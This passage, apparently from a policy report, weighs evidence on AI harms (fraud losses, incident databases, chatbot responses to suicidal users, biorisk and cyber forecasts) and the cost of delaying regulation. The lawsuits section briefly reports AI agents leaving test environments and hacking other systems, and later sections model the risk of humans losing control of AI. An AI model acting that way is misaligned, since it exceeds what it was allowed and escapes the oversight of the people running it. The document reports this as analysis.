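| Litigation | Verdicts, or evidence that companies must hand over | Many lawsuits over chatbots |

### Fraud and data breaches

Fraud is the easiest AI harm to price, because victims report their losses in money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the first count of AI-related complaints by the bureau's internet crime centre. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime of all kinds. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

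The true figure could be far higher, because many victims do not realise that a scammer used AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, cost Americans about $7.3 billion in 2025. Older surveys also suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or consumer organisation. Multiplying reported losses by 20 to correct for this would overstate the total, though, because people who lose a lot are presumably more likely to report it.

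The $893 million could also be too high, because it includes money that scammers would have stolen without AI. The average loss was about $40,000 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 for all complaints, but part of that difference arises because investment scams, which are unusually costly, make up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of the total. Among investment complaints, the average loss was $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. If AI's only effect were to raise the average loss by that difference, it would have added about $116 million to these victims' losses. The figure would be higher if it included victims whom scammers could reach only with AI, but nobody knows how many there were.

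IBM (2026) found a similar gap for data breaches. A quarter of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and these cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. According to Alston Privacy, the figures come from a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered a security incident. The survey did not include organisations that blocked every attack, so it cannot show whether AI made attacks more likely to succeed.

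"AI-enabled" may soon stop being a useful category of attack. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful, but declined to give an answer. They concluded that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use AI in some way, so the label no longer separates one group of attacks from another. The data also conflicted, as recorded breaches across the financial sector rose by 40% in a year, from 927 to 1,300, while those at firms known to be large fell from 117 to 50.

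Comparing losses with their earlier trend avoids the need to label each crime, but the choice of trend matters even more than it did for the 2008 crisis. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. If they had kept growing by the same percentage each year, they would have reached about $40 billion in 2025, and AI would appear to have saved $19 billion. Growth by the same dollar amount each year would have brought them to $19.5 billion, and AI would appear to have cost $1.4 billion. The pandemic also pushed people online in 2020–2022, so neither trend is a good guide to what would have happened without AI.

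Forecasts have a similar weakness. Deloitte, a consultancy, expects American losses from scams in which victims authorise the payment to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. The $3.3 billion gap does not measure the cost of AI fraud, since the lower forecast already includes some of it.

### Counting incidents without counting use

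Incident databases cover many more kinds of harm. By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mainly from news articles, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to sort news coverage, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that had not yet caused harm. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total.

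A rising count of reported AI failures may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists report more of the failures. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that telling these apart requires a *denominator*, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. For self-driving cars, the denominator can be miles driven, which companies record. American regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving such cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

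California requires companies to report every collision involving these cars, so the reports can be used to check how well news-based databases track real events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.12). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

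For chatbots, the databases miss nearly everything. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots responded badly when Americans raised suicide or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, and multiplied the result by the share of poor responses, which fell from about 60% to 8% as OpenAI updated its models.

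| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |

Each conversation became safer, but the number of poor responses grew. The estimate treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, and a poor response is not an injury, so these millions are not a count of people harmed. The estimate also doesn't subtract the people whom a chatbot steered towards help. The databases, by contrast, undercount harm. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025, three individual cases remained. One entry in the same monitor, OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses*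 (2026), records UK losses of over £576 million as a single incident.

In some fields it isn't clear what the denominator of a harm rate should be. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests it could be the number of system outputs, of decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, or of patient visits in which the system is running. A single stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries would give very different rates depending on the denominator. The numerator is uncertain too. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident.

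### Exposure and experiments

Companies log every chatbot message, which should make exposure easier to measure than childhood exposure to lead, but outside researchers mostly cannot see the logs. Even with access, a dose-response curve would soon go out of date. Lead is the same substance every year, but OpenAI's updates changed how ChatGPT responds, so an hour of use in late 2025 was a different exposure from an hour in 2024.

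Randomised experiments can measure some effects on individual users. A 2025 trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different topics of conversation. Participants who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so this may only mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of having one.

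A company could get stronger evidence by introducing a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users. Such tests would not help with fraud or cyberattacks, because criminals would not agree to take part. They also would not help with catastrophes, because no one could ethically risk causing one in an experiment.

### Laws that could serve as comparisons

The best-studied restriction on a chatbot began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as they turned to tools for getting around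 the block. A later study of a larger group by the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

Another group of economists found that, during the ban, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in the least exposed. All of this research estimates what the ban cost, not whether it protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose, so it supplies only the C in the formula for the cost of delay. The ban was also too short and too easy to evade to show what a lasting rule would cost.

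Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. California's law on *frontier* models, the most capable ones, took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers and require them to report only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

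Comparing places with and without these laws will probably understate what they achieve, because companies sell the same models almost everywhere. If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy the European Commission, it may give Americans the safer version too. Suppose a European rule prevents 100 incidents per million users in Europe, and the changes companies extend to the United States prevent 80 per million there. Comparing the two places would show an effect of only 20 per million. The comparison for OxyContin may have had the opposite problem. If Purdue moved its marketing to states without triplicate forms, the measured effect of the forms was too large.

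State comparisons are even less useful for laws on frontier AI models. California's rules bind developers wherever their customers live, so a Texan and a Californian use models made under the same rules. Comparisons are more promising for laws on how chatbots interact with users, because a company can comply with those state by state. New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and a similar California law took effect two months later. But no regional comparison can measure protection against a disaster that would cross borders, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

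The new laws may be more useful as sources of data, though most of the data will stay private. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, however, the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws do not require public disclosure of incidents either.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

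Courts may obtain data that regulators do not. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, and National Law Review compared the cases to the litigation over tobacco, asbestos and opioids. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the cases in detail, and that five of those concern deaths.

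Causation is hard to prove in any of these cases. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports OpenAI's defence that the chatbot had directed a 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. As in the Meta litigation, a verdict for one plaintiff would not show how many deaths the product causes or prevents. The logs that plaintiffs can demand also cover only users.

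State governments have begun to sue as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that state attorneys general filed in October, four months after Florida filed one. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, a claim similar to those states made against Meta. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leaving test environments and hacking other systems. The states cite OpenAI's admissions in their complaints. If these suits end in per-violation penalties, as New Mexico's case did, the totals will again be a poor measure of the size of the harm.

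### What AI rules cost

The net loss from delay also depends on what the rule would cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews official estimates for two California privacy rules that affect AI. One requires risk assessments, and the other lets people opt out of automated decisions. California's economists put the cost of the opt-out rule at $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. Rinehart converted this into $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years at a 2% discount rate. But at that rate the yearly figures add up to only about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, so his total seems to be ten times too high. His total for risk assessments has the same problem.

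Rinehart also asked three chatbots how many hours companies would need to comply. Most of their answers were higher than the official estimates, which he took as a sign that the government was too optimistic. This is weak evidence because nobody has checked the chatbots' answers against the hours companies actually spent.

Rules aimed only at leading developers cost much less. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training the largest models report to it every quarter, and expected the rule to affect at most 15 of them. The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which industry groups thought was too low. The highest cost Rinehart cites is $815,500 a year for each company, or about $12 million for 15. That is about the value the White House put on one life in its opioid estimate for 2023, so the rule would roughly break even if it prevented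 one death a year. Preventing any deaths would depend on officials learning something from the reports and acting on it.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

The International AI Safety Report, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for clear proof of a danger, it may be too late to prevent it.

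In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential but are most concerned about delay. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and point out that calls for more evidence helped the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to find evidence, list 15 ways to do this, and conclude that seven governments, including those of the United States, China and the EU, could do much more.

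Like other famous cases, the tobacco and fossil fuel examples are limited as evidence because both warnings proved true. An industry facing a false alarm would also ask for more evidence, and rightly. But the case for requiring companies to report and test does not depend on these examples. Such rules are useful even if the danger isn't real, because they help officials find out whether it is.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers took a similar position in *Science* in 2025, arguing that AI policy should rest on evidence and help produce it faster, for instance by encouraging tests before a model's release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. California's working group on frontier AI, which reported the same year, also drew on tobacco and energy. Companies in both industries had known more about the harm than they told the public, so the group recommended transparency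 and outside checks on developers' claims. It also argued that modelling and simulations should count as evidence alongside observed harm. All three leaders of the California group also signed the *Science* article, so the two groups' agreement counts for less than it would if their members did not overlap.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They favour reforming institutions and making society better able to absorb harm. If they are right about the pace, governments will have more time to observe harms before they become severe, and the case for acting on forecasts alone is weaker.

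Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether harm will arrive gradually. Harm from fraud does, and a second yearly count from the FBI will show whether AI-related losses are growing. Waiting a year for that count would do modest harm, and officials could tighten a rule afterwards. For the catastrophes that some experts forecast, another year without a disaster would reveal little, because the estimated risk in any one year is usually small. Evidence on those risks has to come from safety tests, near misses and companies' internal records, and governments will see most of it only if they require companies to share it. The 1973 lead rule also produced new evidence, but the EPA already knew that lead was a poison, while officials regulating frontier AI have no equally settled fact to start from.

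## Advanced AI: forecasts and economic models of waiting

Researchers estimate what a rule against AI catastrophes would prevent by collecting *conditional forecasts*, which are estimated probabilities of an outcome if a stated event or policy occurs. They then use the difference between the forecasts with and without the rule in place of a difference between two observed death rates.

### Forecasting an epidemic

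The largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), concerns biological weapons and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Each estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI systems gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

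| Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in force | 0.4% |

One safeguard would have AI companies keep their strongest models private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other would have governments require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. On these medians, the two safeguards together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds.

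The participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most thought that no system would match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later panel overestimated how much AI would help people with practical skills. The non-profit group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. A randomly chosen group could use the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed, and the rest could use only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete all three tasks.

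| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results could easily be due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing those results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major epidemic, 30 did not change it, and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

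Passing a written test and helping a beginner in the laboratory are evidently different abilities. The experts in the 2025 study had expected a system that passed the test to make an epidemic five times more likely. Such systems were on the market within months, yet novices who used the models available in summer 2025 did no better in the laboratory than those who did not. This suggests that the experts' 1.5% estimate was too high for a system that passes the test, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because a trained biologist may gain more than a novice and today's models are stronger.

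### Building a risk estimate from parts

Forecasters can also split a risk into steps and estimate each one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Righetti multiplied the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the chance of getting past the police and other defences, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people it would kill.

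Righetti then supposes that AI coaches people in laboratory work and in planning an attack, so that another 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of people able to make one rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, and their median was lower, at 8,000 expected deaths.

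The 14,000 estimate has a range of 1,200 to 305,000, partly because the share of people who would attempt an attack is uncertain. Righetti puts this share at about three in ten million each year for biologists with laboratory doctorates and lower for everyone else, but there are few past cases of bioterrorism to check these figures against.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has applied the same approach to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they calculated:

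expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is also a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Since the four terms are multiplied, the loss would grow about fivefold if AI raised each by half. Errors compound the same way, so an analyst who mistakenly doubled each term would overstate the loss by a factor of 16.

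Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the terms of the risk estimate for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against smaller firms. This took so long that the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight. For the ransomware attack, which both assessed, the human estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. For two other attacks, the language model's answers implied that AI would reduce losses, partly because its ranges were narrower than the historical data supported. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts identify which terms they disagree about.

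The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published Righetti's study, has since modelled computer worms that destroy data, the best known of which is *NotPetya* (2017). For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small panel estimated the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The panel's median estimate roughly tripled when it assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

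Estimates for cyberattacks can be calibrated against recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) used public incident data this way to propose limits on cyber risk, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical floor. The evidence is therefore weakest for the harms that would cost the most to miss.

### The cost of one year's delay

Conditional forecasts supply most of what is needed to estimate the cost of delay in advance. Replacing observed harm with expected harm, as the Basel Committee did for bank capital, gives:

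D = (p₀ − p₁) × L − B

D is the cost of delaying a rule by one year, and p₀, p₁ and L mean the same as in the Committee's formula, but for the disaster instead of a banking crisis. B is the benefits forgone by having the rule for that year, including the cost of compliance.

The two safeguards from the epidemic study lower the yearly probability of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. At Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, they prevent 21,250 expected deaths a year, worth $212.5 billion at $10 million per death. For B, the yearly cost of the safeguards, this example uses an invented figure of $30 billion, which covers checking DNA orders and the losses to researchers and businesses when companies are barred from publishing their strongest models. One year's delay then costs about $183 billion.

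The table makes each input ten times less favourable to the rule, leaving the others alone.

| Input | Starting value | Cost of delay after the tenfold change | Value at which delay costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly probability | 0.85 points | −$9 billion | 0.12 points |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | −$9 billion | 353,000 |
| Value of preventing a death | $10 million | −$9 billion | $1.4 million |
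| Benefits forgone | $30 billion | −$88 billion | $213 billion |

Any of the four can reverse the sign by itself. Changing any of the first three by the same factor has the same effect, because they are multiplied together. They differ in how likely each is to be wrong by a factor of ten.

The value of preventing a death is the best understood input. American agencies use around $10 million. A lower figure would be appropriate for deaths in poorer countries, but an average below $1.4 million would be unusual for an epidemic that also killed many people in rich ones. The number of deaths is less certain, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti's totals, 14,000 expected deaths at a risk of about 1%, imply around 1.3 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million. This is probably because the totals are medians of simulated results, and multiplying medians doesn't generally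 give the median of the product. Using 1.3 million would halve the benefit without changing the sign of the net benefit.

The fall in probability is by far the weakest input. In the panel that predicted the laboratory trial, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The 0.85-point fall also applies only if AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. If the chance of that in the year of the delay is one in ten, and the safeguards achieve nothing otherwise, the expected fall is 0.085 points and delay saves $9 billion. This somewhat understates the safeguards' effect, since screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who had no help from AI. Still, whether AI has given non-experts this ability matters more to the calculation than any economic assumption.

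Evidence about that ability can therefore be very valuable. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. On the example's other assumptions, reducing the risk by 0.4 percentage points is worth $100 billion a year, so such a trial result would justify the safeguards if they removed at least a third of the added risk.

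Benefits forgone are hard to bound because they depend on the kind of rule. Checking DNA orders costs little, but a rule that also slowed medical research could lead to deaths. If the safeguards delayed treatments that would have saved 21,250 people that year, they would have no net benefit at any monetary value per death, because that value would multiply both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused by the delay.

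### How much a rule would lower the risk

Unlike the epidemic study, the broadest survey of AI risks did not describe its safeguards. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 from each of 24 risks, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% in the first case and 12% in the second. The corresponding averages were 21% and 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% and 7% for competition between developers.

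Saeri and colleagues kept the second scenario vague because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The ten-point falls are therefore not tied to a specified policy.

A second problem is that the definition of catastrophe covers either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage. At $10 million per death, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A ten-point fall in the probability of catastrophe over five years is therefore worth at least $10 billion if the experts were thinking of the financial threshold, and at least $1 trillion if they were thinking of deaths.

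Other panels compare slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves, for any reason, so the eight-point gap is not an estimate of how much risk a law slowing AI would remove. Progress might be slow because AI proved harder to build, which would make everyone safer, whereas a government that slowed its own companies might leave foreign ones advancing rapidly.

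Conditional forecasts can also mislead in the other direction, because governments tend to adopt strict rules after something alarming happens. A forecaster who hears that a strict rule is in force may reasonably infer that the danger was greater than expected, and give a higher probability of disaster even if the rule works. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine a rule adopted for unrelated reasons, though few people find that easy.

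Some rules may also help attackers more than defenders. Keeping strong models private is one of the safeguards in the epidemic study, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when it would leave attackers ahead. A state agency or rich criminal group may steal a withheld model or find a foreign equivalent, while a small organisation defending its network usually cannot. In Commey's baseline, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having found one and a defender 50%. Withholding may still be the better policy, because it keeps casual criminals out and nobody can recall a published model. The argument also applies better to software, where defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, than to biological viruses.

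The cost of delaying a rule also depends on what the rule limits and how many companies it covers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Each company gains the whole advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In this scenario, racing takes 18 months with a 75% risk of humans losing control of AI, while a common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company held back, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would leave the risk at 53.6%.

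### Disagreement and untestable probabilities

Experts disagree most about the largest disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts about genetically engineered pandemics. For a coming period of raised danger, the specialists' expected death rate was 0.046% of humanity a year, 11 times the superforecasters' 0.0041%. The two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction differed by a factor of more than 100.

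How an analyst combines such answers can matter as much as whom they ask. In one survey of 1,321 AI researchers on existential risk from AI, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. If every respondent deserves equal weight, an estimate of expected loss needs something closer to the mean, so the medians that most of these studies report probably make delay look less costly. But a few extreme answers can dominate the mean, and neither choice is clearly right without a record of past disasters to show who is well calibrated.

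*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models given the same survey question produced a mean estimate of 10.2%, with 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models' estimates were closer together. These results do not resolve the matter, because the models are trained on much the same texts and their agreement may reflect the published debate better than it reflects the danger.

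Even ten years without an epidemic would hardly show which forecaster is right. If one puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.25%, the chance of ten such years is 97% on the lower estimate and 88% on the higher. Forecasters can demonstrate their accuracy only on related questions that resolve sooner, such as the laboratory trial and reported cybercrime losses. For 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the FBI's next yearly count will test that. Accuracy on such questions is only a partial guide to accuracy on epidemic risk. Among the forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial, estimates of epidemic risk still ranged from 0.01% at the lower quartile to about 0.7% at the upper.

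### What economists assume about learning

Even if the probabilities were agreed, a government would still have to decide how long to wait. That decision depends on what waiting achieves, and economic models differ mainly on this point.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns just by letting time pass. In their model each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

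gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it

where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. Someone who starts with μ at 10% and λ at 10% a year would, after ten quiet years, have a μ of about 4%. The best course is therefore to adopt slowly and speed up as confidence grows.

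Surprisingly, the model implies that beyond some point, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when future gains are very large, a short delay loses relatively little of their value. The second reason depends on treating society as a single household that lives forever, so nobody in the model dies while waiting for the gains.

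Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that harms come to light at the same rate however many people use the technology. In a 2025 paper, the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology, so early adoption can reveal a problem sooner and waiting may only postpone its discovery. Each assumption fits some hazards. Chatbots' poor responses to suicidal users could come to light only through use. But when harm takes as long to appear as asbestos cancers did, selling more of the product increases the number of victims much faster than it improves knowledge of the harm.

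Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and add a company that knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The cap works because the company can still go slower to keep open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also protects everyone else. The result doesn't determine how fast the limit should be, so a regulator must still work that out from its own estimates of the benefits and dangers, which forecasters dispute.

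Besides providing information, waiting can reduce risk if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Jones (2025) estimates the value of reducing that risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over the twenty years in which the danger might arise, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios Jones considers, even if future generations are given no value.

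That arithmetic gives the value of removing the whole risk. If a programme removes only a hundredth of it, each person should be willing to pay $1,000. A programme's value therefore depends heavily on how much safety a dollar or a month of research produces, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models regulation under this uncertainty. In the model, the regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI at about 1%. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

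In the scenario, the most advanced system would be 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. Development may take up to 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay. The company can keep its promises on both danger and delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, and somewhat more in practice, because development also needs computing power. One policy that comes close to this limit does the safety research first and then follows the original development path. The company can catch up because computing power keeps growing while it waits. This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI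 services.

Gan describes those figures as a scenario, not a forecast, and took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan leaves risk and services in separate units, but they can be compared by giving the services an illustrative dollar value. If five years of AI services were worth $10,000 to each American, losing 13% would cost $1,300, the same as a 0.013% risk of death if a life is valued at $10 million. The policy would then be worthwhile even if the risk at full speed were around one in 7,000. Very few of the experts who take the danger seriously put it that low, so if people lost only convenience and income by waiting, the experts' disagreements about the size of the risk would hardly affect whether the policy was worthwhile.

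### Lives lost by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others point out that delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. If, at the extreme, AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.73% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.73 percentage points. Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, unless AI also gave the old many more years.

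Forecasters expect large benefits, though not on that scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a world of rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can now eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. If AI prevented a million deaths a year, the threshold for a year's delay would drop to about 0.012 points. The ten-year rise implies a much larger benefit, so the threshold probably lies between the two.

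In Gan's racing scenario, a common limit on research saves more lives than it loses in expectation, even if AI could have prevented all deaths. The limit delays the most advanced AI by 51 months, which would lead to 255 million deaths under that assumption. But it also lowers the risk of losing control of AI from 75% to 4.1%, which saves 5.8 billion expected lives if losing control would kill everyone. The expected lives saved and lost are equal only when the risk at full speed is about 3%. Many forecasters put the risk below that, including the median expert, who gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, assuming rapid progress.

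Slowing AI development does not always make people safer. Gan separates the danger of building a more capable system from the danger of having an existing one in use. A pause prevents the first danger while it lasts but prolongs the second. Extending a pause by a month is worthwhile only if the safety knowledge gained outweighs the extra exposure, a condition Gan traces to earlier work by Binder and Bostrom. If existing systems were the main danger and safety research achieved little, a pause would increase the total risk.

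The value placed on people not yet born can also determine whether a delay is worthwhile. A year's delay would do them little harm, because they would be born into a world with advanced AI either way, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Suppose two officials agree that a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points and that AI would end all deaths from disease and old age. The official who counts only the living finds that waiting would save about 25 million expected lives and lose up to 60 million. The other also counts ten future people for everyone now alive, and finds that waiting would save about 270 million expected lives.
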